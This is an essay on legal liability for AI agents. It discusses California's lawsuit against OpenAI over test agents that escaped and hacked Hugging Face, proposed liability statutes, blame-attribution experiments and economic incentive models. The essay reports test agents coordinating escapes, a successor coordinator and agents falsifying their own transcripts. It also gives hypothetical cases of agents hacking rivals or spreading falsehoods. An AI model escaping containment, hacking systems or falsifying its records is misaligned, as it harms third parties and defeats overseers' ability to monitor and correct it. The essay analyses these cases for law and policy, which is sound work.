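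Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about who discovered the break-in. Bonta says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. Either way, OpenAI found out after the attack was over.

Bonta relies on two kinds of claim. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. This claim may be the easiest part of the case to prove, because it depends on what OpenAI said and did, and he doesn't have to show that anyone intended a hack.

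The other claim is public nuisance, which traditionally covers things like a blocked road or a polluted river, and in California means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. States have recently tried to apply it to products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over the sale of opioids in 2021. California's claim against OpenAI is closer to the traditional cases in one respect, because OpenAI was running these agents itself, like a company whose factory pollutes a river, rather than selling them. However, a court may doubt that the danger still exists if OpenAI has fixed its test environment, and Bonta will have to show that the other incidents reveal a continuing problem.

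He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking the return of money that people lost and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each loss of control counts as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson because the company had made so many misleading statements about its pelvic implants. OpenAI could therefore face much larger penalties for its public statements about its tests than for the tests themselves.

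Hugging Face might get nothing from this lawsuit. Penalties go to the government. Restitution normally returns money the defendant took, but a hacked company's losses are mostly what it spends on investigating and repairing the damage. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover those costs.

### "Every major AI lab"

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. OpenAI added that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards.

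The incidents at Anthropic suggest that OpenAI is right about the facts, but its reply is weaker as a legal defense. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The reply also undermines any claim that the attack was unforeseeable, because a company can't easily say it was surprised by a problem it describes as common to the industry.

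It is more persuasive as a complaint about fairness, which a lawsuit filed four days earlier partly addresses. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits cite the false tip in Philadelphia and an intrusion into an Australian government health database, among other incidents. They use the same state law as Bonta, but as private plaintiffs they must also show that they lost money or property.

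OpenAI could make the more serious defense that somebody has to find out what a dangerous model can do before its public release, and that a test with all the safeguards on would not show this. But weaker safeguards inside the model call for stronger containment around it, as in a laboratory that studies a live virus.

### Why hacking law may not apply

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. A prosecutor would have to find someone who intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. The agents may have behaved as if they had that intent, but nobody can prosecute software. OpenAI's engineers, who can be prosecuted, wanted the agents to stay where they were.

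A corporation's intention normally comes from its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew, so that a bank could not escape liability by keeping each of them partly ignorant. That could help show what OpenAI knew, since one team had seen the message board in May and other staff had traced activity to it in June. But courts have been much less willing to combine employees' knowledge into an intention that no single employee had. Deliberately avoiding the truth can also count as knowing it, but carelessly missing it does not.

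The appeals court's ruling about Perplexity's shopping assistant would support only part of a prosecutor's case against OpenAI. If an AI agent is a tool and the person using it is the one who enters a website, then OpenAI entered Hugging Face. But Perplexity's users meant to visit Amazon, while OpenAI didn't mean to enter Hugging Face, and entering by accident isn't breaking in.

Vicarious liability fails at an earlier point because, as with the shop's AI marketing agent, software can't commit a wrong for which an employer would be liable. If a human tester had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an assignment, OpenAI might have had to pay even if it had supervised the tester well. Instead, Hugging Face has to show that OpenAI itself was at fault.

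Whether the harm was intended affects what a victim can recover. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, but only if they can prove intent. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but victims often can't use it to recover purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's highest court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income in negligence unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. It is debatable whether stolen credentials and a week of repairs count as property damage.

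Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that existing state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both be used to hold AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He agreed that the need to prove intent could limit the use of criminal law, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

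Ohm's confidence in tort law seems justified for the Hugging Face attack, where there were weeks of warnings. The harder case is a developer that built good containment, monitored it properly and still lost control of an agent. The victim then bears the loss, because nobody intended the harm or was careless.

### Tests and customers' agents

In a test, the developer is effectively the user as well. It chooses the task, switches off safeguards, pays for the computers and can end the run. The usual arguments about misuse, modification and careless supervision don't arise, because the developer would be making them against itself. It also holds all the evidence, which is why Bonta complains so much about missing information.

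The case is different when a customer's agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to match a rival's prices, and the agent breaks into the rival's computer to read next month's price list. The owner asked for something lawful, the developer never knew about the task, and a deployer may have connected the agent to the tools that made the break-in possible. Each of the three contributed a little and can blame the other two.

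The distinction also affects whether a court would apply strict liability without a new statute. American courts already impose it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where people can get hurt despite reasonable care. One condition is that the activity is uncommon. Setting thousands of agents to attack software may meet that condition, since few companies do it. Using an agent for errands probably wouldn't, because millions of people do. Courts usually also require a serious risk of physical harm, which would exclude many hacks but perhaps not an attack on a hospital.

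### Who would pay, and on what proof

Legislators have enacted one modest legal fix and proposed several bigger ones. Two versions of step 4 of the shop example show how these fixes differ. In the first, an agent escapes from a developer's test, finds the shop's idle advertising account and spends $3,000 from the card on file. Its advertisements falsely claim that the rival shop sells used raincoats as new, and the rival loses $20,000 in sales. In the second, the spending, advertisements and lost sales are the same, but the agent is one that the owner used last winter and forgot to disconnect.

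| Rule | Who may have to pay | What the victim must prove | The rival's $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 (in force) | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | Carelessness, or another existing ground | Recoverable if someone was careless |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (federal bill) | Developer or operator | Recklessness, in a hacking incident | Probably not recoverable |
| Rhode Island bill | Developer | An act that would be wrongful in a human, which the user neither intended nor could foresee | Probably recoverable |
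| Strict liability for the most powerful systems (proposal) | Any company responsible for the system | That the system caused the harm | Probably recoverable in full from any of them |

California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, stops defendants from claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", but that would be no defense in an ordinary damages suit in California. The statute doesn't create a new claim, so in the first version of step 4 the rival still has to show that the developer's test was careless and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. In the second version, the rival can also sue the owner, who can't argue that the agent acted alone but can argue that no reasonable person would expect software from last winter to start a smear campaign.

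Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act after the summer's incidents. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. According to Roll Call, Hawley said in announcing the bill that it would hold developers responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

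Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. That is easier to prove than an intention to hack, so the bill would narrow the gap in criminal law. It would do less for victims' claims, because anyone who can prove recklessness can already prove carelessness. The bill might still help victims if it covers financial losses that negligence law leaves out. In step 4, the shop owner could argue that the agent hacked into the idle account and claim the $3,000 if the developer had ignored earlier escapes. The bill wouldn't help the rival, whose loss came from a lie rather than hacking.

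Rhode Island's bill would make even a careful developer liable to people other than the user for harm its agent causes. This would apply if the agent's behavior would have been a civil wrong or a crime had a human done it, and if the user neither intended the harm nor could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill supplies the missing step in vicarious liability by treating the agent as if it could commit a wrong. A human marketing assistant who carelessly published the lie about the raincoats would be liable for it, so the developer would be too.

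A developer could try to exploit the condition about the user by sending users a long list of things its agent might do, so that every harm counts as foreseeable. In the second version of step 4, the developer might produce an email from last winter warning that connected agents "may take unexpected actions". A court should give such a warning little weight, because it doesn't tell the owner what to expect or what to do about it. An alert that the agent had just opened an advertising account should count for more. The condition also causes a problem in tests, where the developer is the user. If the developer could have foreseen the harm, as California says OpenAI could, the bill might not apply on a literal reading. The victim could then sue for negligence instead, which would partly fill the gap.

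Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, would go further for the most powerful systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes strict, joint and several liability for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with lighter rules for weaker or narrower systems. The rival could collect the full $20,000 from either the company that trained the model or the one that built the agent around it, and the two companies would then have to settle their shares. The main dispute would be over which systems qualify. An agent that can find an idle account and run a campaign by itself looks fairly autonomous and general, but its developer would surely argue that it was only a narrow advertising tool.

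Any strict liability rule faces a constitutional problem with the rival's defamation claim, because the US Supreme Court held in 1974 that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern. A false criminal accusation would be a matter of public concern, even if a dispute over raincoats may not be. Rhode Island's approach might survive because it requires the agent to have behaved as a careless person would, but no court has decided whether carelessness attributed to software is enough. The constitutional problem does not affect the claims over the hacking or the $3,000.

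(The AI LEAD Act might also help the rival, but often only if the developer could have foreseen the risk.)

### Objections from developers

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run the model or change it. After that, the developers can't monitor the copies, add safeguards to them or switch them off. If developers had to pay for all the harm that any copy did, few would publish a capable model, and researchers and small businesses would lose access to models they can inspect and run cheaply.

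This objection is strongest when somebody else has removed the safeguards or trained the model to do harm. A sensible law would then blame that person, as would a condition like Rhode Island's if it covers people who modify a model as well as users. The objection is weaker when the harm comes from the model as published, because the developer chose a form of release it could not reverse and the victim had no say. The issue is becoming more pressing, since OpenAI expects open-source models to soon be about as capable as its July agents. The hardest case is when someone makes a harmless change and the model later misbehaves in a way that nobody can trace to either that person or the developer.

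Strict liability could also drive out small developers. OpenAI can pay for a hack, but one such incident might bankrupt a company with five employees, and insurers have little experience to help them price the risk. Only the largest companies might remain. Strict liability could instead apply only to models above a certain size or capability. This would protect the many small developers who build their agents on someone else's large model, and the victim could collect from the company that trained it. But if a small company sells an agent that can do a million dollars' worth of damage, requiring it to carry insurance seems fairer than making a hacked hospital bear the loss.

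The most basic objection is that it's unfair to make a company pay when it took every reasonable precaution. But the law makes dog owners and employers pay even when they were careful, and developers are at least as able to spread the cost among their customers. If the developer doesn't bear the loss, it usually falls on someone who never used the product. This reply works only if the agent's behavior was wrongful, though. If an agent truthfully reports that a rival's raincoats leak, the rival loses sales too, and nobody should pay for that. So even a strict rule needs a test for what the agent did wrong. Rhode Island's bill has one, while a rule that required only causation would need one from existing law.

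A narrower worry is that companies might search their records less carefully if they had to pay for each incident they found. Anthropic found its first three intrusions through such a search. Wijk and colleagues similarly knew that their own report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. A duty to report incidents, with lower penalties for prompt disclosure, would address much of this worry but not all of it, because the victims of a disclosed incident would still want compensation.

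### Identifying and punishing the agent

All these laws place responsibility on a human or a company, which is difficult when nobody knows who is running the agent. In step 4, the rival sees only an advertisement from the shop's account, and the shop owner knows nothing about it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems identifiers that could lead to information about the system and its past incidents. With an identifier on the campaign, the advertising platform could tell the rival which company's agent had bought it. This seems useful under any of the rules above, although an escaped agent using a stolen account is the least likely to carry an identifier.

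A bolder idea is to make the agent itself legally responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a new kind of corporation that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. If its agents did harm, a court could take its money, so agents that needed the money to pursue their goals would have a reason to avoid causing harm. Victims could collect damages from the corporation without proving what any human intended.

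The July attack shows how hard it would be to punish an individual agent. About 700 agents took part, many of them copies of the same model. One coordinator, which had taken over as an earlier agent's designated successor, sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Many runs ended on July 12. A court that wanted to punish the ringleader would have to decide whether the ringleader was one finished run, its successor or the model behind them all. OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, which is perhaps the nearest thing to a prison sentence, but it did so to protect itself and the public, and it could do so without giving the model a new legal status.

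Punishment also might not deter such agents. Some of them risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that helped the group, so a threat to one agent might not have stopped the others. Punishment may instead teach an agent to avoid detection. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. Courts could not rely on an agent's own record, so any system of identifiers or sanctions would need logs that the agent can't alter.

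A corporation run by agents may also be unable to compensate its victims. An owner could give it $500, and it could then do $20,000 worth of damage. Ordinary companies create the same risk, which is one reason the law makes drivers and some businesses carry insurance. The humans who set up an AI corporation would have to provide it with a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

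## How people divide credit and blame in experiments

American juries will often decide who was careless and how to divide the fault, whatever rules legislators write for AI agents. Jurors are instructed on the law by a judge, but they also have their own ideas about who deserves blame. Public opinion matters even more outside court, because an artist's reputation or a company's sales depend on whom people credit and blame. Few of those people know the legal tests. Researchers study these opinions by describing something an AI system did and asking members of the public who was responsible.

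### Less credit, the same blame

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who use generative AI can lose credit for good results while still deserving blame for bad ones. For example, someone who publishes a helpful article by ChatGPT deserves less credit than if they had written it themselves, but they may deserve just as much blame if the article is harmful.

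The argument is that a person normally has to make an effort, show talent or sacrifice something to earn credit, but can earn blame just by being careless. A chatbot takes over most of the effort of writing, but the user can still be careless about what they publish. A pharmacist who prints an AI-written leaflet with the wrong dose is to blame even if the prompt was one line long.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that this will produce "achievement gaps" at work. If people's jobs change from writing reports to supervising the AI that writes them, no employee will be able to take credit for good reports, but the supervisors will still be held responsible for mistakes. That would give people a reason to avoid AI or hide that they use it.

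The argument seems right for someone who reads a result and then publishes it, like the shop owner in step 2. It is weaker when an agent acts overnight and the user cannot check its work, because the user may not have been careless. It also probably undervalues supervision, since an editor who finds the one false claim in forty AI-written pages has shown some skill.

### Robin's blog post

In 2023, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested the idea on 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore (*Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, 2024). Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. In one version, Robin had written the post by hand, using information from the internet. In the others, Robin had used a standard model such as ChatGPT or a personalized one, trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very useful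 or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated the credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

The table gives the change in points compared with writing by hand. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalized model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
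| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but did not clearly reduce the blame in any of them. One American participant explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." British participants blamed Robin more when Robin used AI.

The personalized model restored much of the lost credit. Robin got 14 to 18 points more with it than with the standard model in Britain, the United States and Singapore, though the difference in China was small and could be due to chance. A programming error spoiled the handwritten version in Singapore, so the table leaves that country out. Participants seem to have given Robin credit for the earlier writing that went into the model. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports a similar result from two studies in which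 774 British participants looked at identical paintings. They gave the artist more credit, and were more willing to recognize authorship and commercial rights, when they believed the AI had been personalized to that artist.

Robin skims the post in every version, including the handwritten one. The experiment therefore shows that using AI does not excuse carelessness, but not how people would judge a careful user. Earp and colleagues asked participants only about Robin, so the credit Robin lost could have gone to the developer, the model or nobody. Participants gave Robin more blame than credit even when Robin used no AI, but the two ratings used different scales and are hard to compare.

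### Dividing the money for a portrait

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the picture, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code Obvious had apparently reused with few changes. Christie's publicity said an algorithm had created the portrait.

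Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, asked people to judge a similar case. The humans involved were an artist who trained the algorithm, a curator who chose the picture, a technologist who invented the learning method, and the crowd whose pictures were the training data. Some participants read that the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and others that it violated copyright and incurred a fine.

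In the second of two studies, about 320 participants read about an AI described either as the artist's tool or as a humanlike artist that acted for itself. Those who read about the humanlike AI held the artist less responsible and the technologist and the AI more responsible. They also assigned more of the money, whether a reward or a fine, to the technologist and less to the artist. Credit and blame therefore both shifted towards the developer, as the simple hypothesis predicts. Overall, participants still rated the artist the most responsible person, ahead of the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

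The two descriptions differed both in what the AI did and in how humanlike it sounded, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference had the effect. This matters in practice because a company can change its advertising without changing its product. If the wording alone has this effect, a developer that markets its agent as a brilliant colleague may attract blame along with the credit. The artist in this story had also trained an algorithm, which is much more than most users of an image generator do now.

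### Two drivers and one crash

Experiments on cars suggest that blame often stays with the human. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) describes a car with a main driver and a backup driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's errors. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was steering safely until the backup swerved into a pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the backup, human or machine, because only the backup had made a mistake.

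In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first study of 786 people. They gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone but 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching it, although it had made the same mistake.

The gap nearly disappeared in the best sample. When Awad and Levine presented the crash as a newspaper article to 375 people, the human got 10.7 points more than the machine. When they repeated this with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the difference was 2.6 points. That difference was still unlikely to be due to chance, but it would hardly affect a verdict. The drop also suggests that these figures depend heavily on who takes part.

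Awad and Levine feared that juries would be too lenient with carmakers and suggested that federal safety rules might be necessary. The jury in the Key Largo crash case put two thirds of the fault on the driver, but it also ordered Tesla to pay heavy punitive damages.

### A request to "generate money quickly"

An AI agent has more freedom than a car, and its user may have no duty to watch it. *Who is responsible? (2025)* describes an earlier experiment in which participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed its human partner.

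*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens as user input shrinks. British and American participants read about Henry Brown, who uses a popular AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, he tells it to get money by breaking into the bank. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack. In a third, he only mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI chooses both the goal and the method.

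Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100. A later experiment with about 160 people added the developer to the first two versions.

| Blame | User sets goal and means | User sets only the goal | AI sets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, no developer in the story | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| AI, no developer in the story | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| User, developer in the story | 88 | 36 | not tested |
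| AI, developer in the story | 49 | 68 | not tested |
| Developer | 78 | 82 | not tested |

When the AI chooses the means, the user's blame falls sharply, and most of the increase in blame goes to the AI. The developer's rating rises by only about four points, which could easily be chance. But it was already high, so the developer is now rated the most blameworthy human. If a jury divided fault between the developer and the user in proportion to these ratings, the developer's share would rise from 47% to 69%.

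Henry still gets about 49 points of blame in the third version, although he asked for nothing. People apparently want to blame a human, and he was the only human available. When the developer appeared in the second version, Henry's blame fell from 50 to 36, while the AI's did not clearly change. An experiment that leaves out the developer may therefore exaggerate how much people blame the user.

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the bank. In both roles, participants blamed humans more than AIs for the same conduct. They gave the human who decided to hack the bank 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. They gave the AI that made the innocent request 26 points, about half of what Henry got for making it.

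In the car experiments, by contrast, people blamed the human more than the machine. The difference is probably that the backup driver had neglected a duty, whereas Henry's request was innocent and the AI chose the crime. If so, blame depends more on what the user did wrong than on how much the user did.

People also blamed the user less when the AI was described in more detail. When Carro and Lagnado described it as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, Henry's blame for the vague request dropped from 50 to 28.

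### Testing for a shift to the developer

The bank experiment can't show whether blame moves to the developer, because the developer's conduct changed along with the user's. When Henry ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. When he asked only for money, the developer had not tested it properly. Knowingly releasing a dangerous system is arguably worse than failing to test it, so this difference may have hidden a real increase in the developer's blame when Henry asked only for money.

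A better test would keep the developer's conduct the same and vary only what the user does, from giving exact instructions to giving none. Participants would rate the credit or blame due to the user, the developer, any deployer and the AI, for good outcomes as well as bad ones. If responsibility shifts to the developer, the developer's rating should rise as the user does less. If only the AI's rating rises, people are blaming the machine, and the result in court depends on what jurors do when they learn that they can't hold the AI liable.

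### When jurors can't blame the machine

The mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues tracked where that blame went. In one of its cases, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it. Three jurors first divided the fault in identical percentages, then had to divide it again with the AI excluded. The company in the table had both developed and deployed the system.

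| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss were $100,000 and each defendant paid only its own share, the company would owe $55,000 under the first juror's split, which gave it all of the AI's fault. It would owe $47,000 under the second juror's split, which kept everyone's fault except the AI's in roughly the original proportions. It would owe $30,000 under the third's, which raised the shares of the author and the editor and reduced the company's.

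In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the company did not take over the AI's whole share. This overstates the problem because it includes jurors who scaled up everyone's share, much as American courts usually do when one defendant can't pay. Even allowing for this, the victim or the user took on extra fault in 27% of the answers. So people who blame the AI can't be assumed to blame its developer too. One juror put 65% of the fault for some deleted business files on the AI and didn't blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

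Seeing the AI as humanlike does not seem to explain this. Epstein and colleagues found that people who saw the art program as more humanlike held it more responsible. But Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault jurors assigned to the AI and how humanlike they found the AI systems they used themselves. These jurors had first passed a lesson on legal fault, which may have made such impressions matter less.

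### How far a survey can predict a verdict

Mock jurors read a paragraph of settled facts, whereas real jurors hear witnesses who disagree, see photographs of the victim, and have to reach a verdict together. The bank story, for example, states as fact that the AI decided on the crime by itself, which a real developer would probably dispute. Participants in these experiments also didn't have to pay damages or face the person who would.

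Nguyen and colleagues partly addressed the lack of stakes by showing jurors how their percentages would turn into money. They also taught some jurors rules under which a small change in fault could leave the victim with nothing or make the company liable for the whole loss. Only 10 of 258 answers from jurors who had learned a rule crossed its threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had not. One juror raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could owe the whole loss, and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the story.

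The samples are also unusual. Many of these researchers recruited through Prolific and Mechanical Turk, websites that pay people for small online tasks. Everyone in the mock-jury study had a university degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Opinions may have changed since these studies. Awad and Levine began collecting answers in 2017, and Earp and colleagues finished in September 2023, before most people had used an AI agent. People who have since seen their agent make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, may judge Henry Brown differently.

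## What the shift does to developers' incentive to align their systems

Jurors decide who should pay for an accident after it happens, while economists are more interested in whether the prospect of paying would have led someone to prevent it. Developers are the obvious people to hold liable, since they can change how an agent behaves and most users can't. But developers have other ways to avoid paying besides making an agent safer, and often one of them is cheaper.

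### The accident model

Economists usually start from a simple model of care, which Shavell (2005) sets out in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be what the developer spends on care and y what the user spends, counting the user's time. Both kinds of care lower p(x, y), the probability of an accident that does harm H. Society does best when the total of these costs is as small as possible:

x + y + p(x, y)H

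The last term is the expected harm, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts as $10,000. A developer that pays only a share s of the loss has a different total to minimize:

x + s·p(x, y)H

If s is 1, the developer's total differs from society's only by y, which the developer doesn't control, so the choice that minimizes the developer's total also minimizes society's. If s is smaller, the developer still bears the full burden of its own care but gets only part of the benefit.

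Suppose the developer of the heating agent that burst the shop's pipe could add a safeguard that keeps the frost protection on. The safeguard would cost $30,000 and would cut the expected harm to all the agent's customers and their neighbors from $80,000 to $30,000.

| Developer's share of the loss | Its total cost without the safeguard | Its total cost with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80,000 | $60,000 |
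| 60% | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| One third | $26,667 | $40,000 |

The safeguard costs $30,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm, so society is better off with it. A developer that bears the whole loss will buy it, and one that bears 60% will break even. A developer that bears one third, about the share of fault that the Florida jury gave Tesla, saves money by leaving the safeguard out. In the burst-pipe example, the developer's share rose from 15% to 60% once the owner stopped steering the agent. That rise would be just enough for this developer to break even on the safeguard.

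Leaving part of the loss on users makes sense if they can reduce it. Suppose they can check the agent's plans at a cost of $5,000 in time. When they steer closely, their checks cut the expected harm by $20,000, so they will check if they bear at least a quarter of the loss. When the agent acts overnight, the checks catch very little and cut the expected harm by only $2,000. Users then won't check even if they bear the whole loss, and they would be right not to, because the checks cost more than the harm they prevent. Leaving users a share of the loss in that case hardly makes them more careful, and it gives the developer less reason to be careful.

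In theory, courts could avoid this problem by judging care correctly. Under a perfect negligence rule, a developer that installs the safeguard owes nothing, and one that omits it owes the full $80,000 if the users were careful, so the developer will install it. Shavell shows that comparative fault works just as well under these ideal conditions, because each side expects the other to be careful and does not want to be the only careless one. But a developer that expects its users to be careless also expects to share the blame. It will then spend $30,000 on the safeguard only if its share of the $80,000 would be above 37.5%, so a one-third share is still too small.

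Customers may also push a developer to be safer without a lawsuit, by paying less for a dangerous product. In Shavell's model, this works perfectly if customers can see how risky each company's product is. If they know only the average risk, a company can't charge more for being safer, and without liability it spends nothing on care. Most users of AI agents are probably closer to knowing only the average risk. People who aren't customers, such as the tenant under the shop, can't apply this pressure.

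### Running agents too often

In the model so far, the developer always offers the agent and chooses only how much care to take. Suppose it could also sell the same agent to a second group of shops and earn $40,000 before paying for safety. The safeguard would cost another $30,000 and leave $30,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, a developer with the safeguard owes nothing for that harm, so it expands and keeps $10,000. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $20,000, so it doesn't expand.

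Strict liability gives the better answer here if the $40,000 is the expansion's entire benefit. But the shops might also save $50,000 in heating that the developer can't charge for, in which case the expansion is worthwhile and strict liability prevents it. This is a central objection to strict liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* by Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. General-purpose models produce large benefits for people who never pay the developer, and a rule that charges developers for all the harm without crediting them for those benefits will discourage some activity that is worthwhile overall.

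Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court can't observe, which negligence doesn't. A court can find out whether a car had working brakes, but not how often the driver checked the mirror. A negligence rule therefore gives the driver no incentive to check it, while having to pay for every accident does. Much of the work of aligning an AI system is similarly hard for a court to observe. A court might find out that the heating agent lacked a safeguard, but it would struggle to judge whether the developer's researchers had tried hard enough to understand why the agent ignored instructions.

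### Harms larger than the company

The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company can't lose more than it has, so if an accident would bankrupt it anyway, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm is even worse.

An example from Ramakrishnan shows how strong this effect can be. A developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns add each program's cost to the expected loss.

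| Program | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for society | Total for the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society should want the comprehensive program, but the developer will choose the basic one. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a developer that takes enough care can escape liability altogether. He thinks this gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programs, but the arithmetic supports him only on the advanced one. If a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe no damages, which is better than the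 $60 million total for the basic program. If the court insists on the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million total, so it would stay with the basic program and risk liability.

After a disaster, liability can even encourage a developer to take more risks. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the verdict. It has reason to release a risky new model, which economists would call gambling for resurrection, because a success could save the company and another disaster would cost it nothing more.

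### Harms that nobody traces or sues over

Courts usually hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If any of five companies' agents could have leaked a customer's data, each with a 20% probability, the customer can't win against any of them, so liability gives none of them a reason to be careful. Under Shavell's alternative, proportional liability, each company would pay 20% of the loss. This restores the right incentive if the court estimates the probabilities well. If it uses market shares instead, a company with an unusually safe agent pays as much as a rival with a dangerous agent and the same market share.

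When AI agents cause harm, a victim may not be able to identify the companies involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an assistant speed up their home internet connection. Seventeen copies of the assistant consult other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a simpler case in which a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim never learns that AI was involved.

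Many victims also know whom to blame and still don't sue. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident that is certain to happen does $100 of harm, a lawsuit costs the victim $200, and $1 of care would reduce the risk to 1%. The victim has no reason to sue, so the injurer has no reason to spend the dollar. The shopping agent that chose a $450 coffee machine over the same one at $425 did this kind of harm. Nobody hires a lawyer over $25, even if the developer's agent does it a million times. (Class actions exist for such cases, but many software contracts rule them out.)

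The textbook answer is to raise damages. If only one victim in four recovers anything, a company that pays that victim four times the harm has the same incentive as if it had paid all four. Shavell would reserve this for harms that are easy to hide or that people seldom sue over, because extra damages make injurers too cautious when they can't escape detection.

### Weil's remedies

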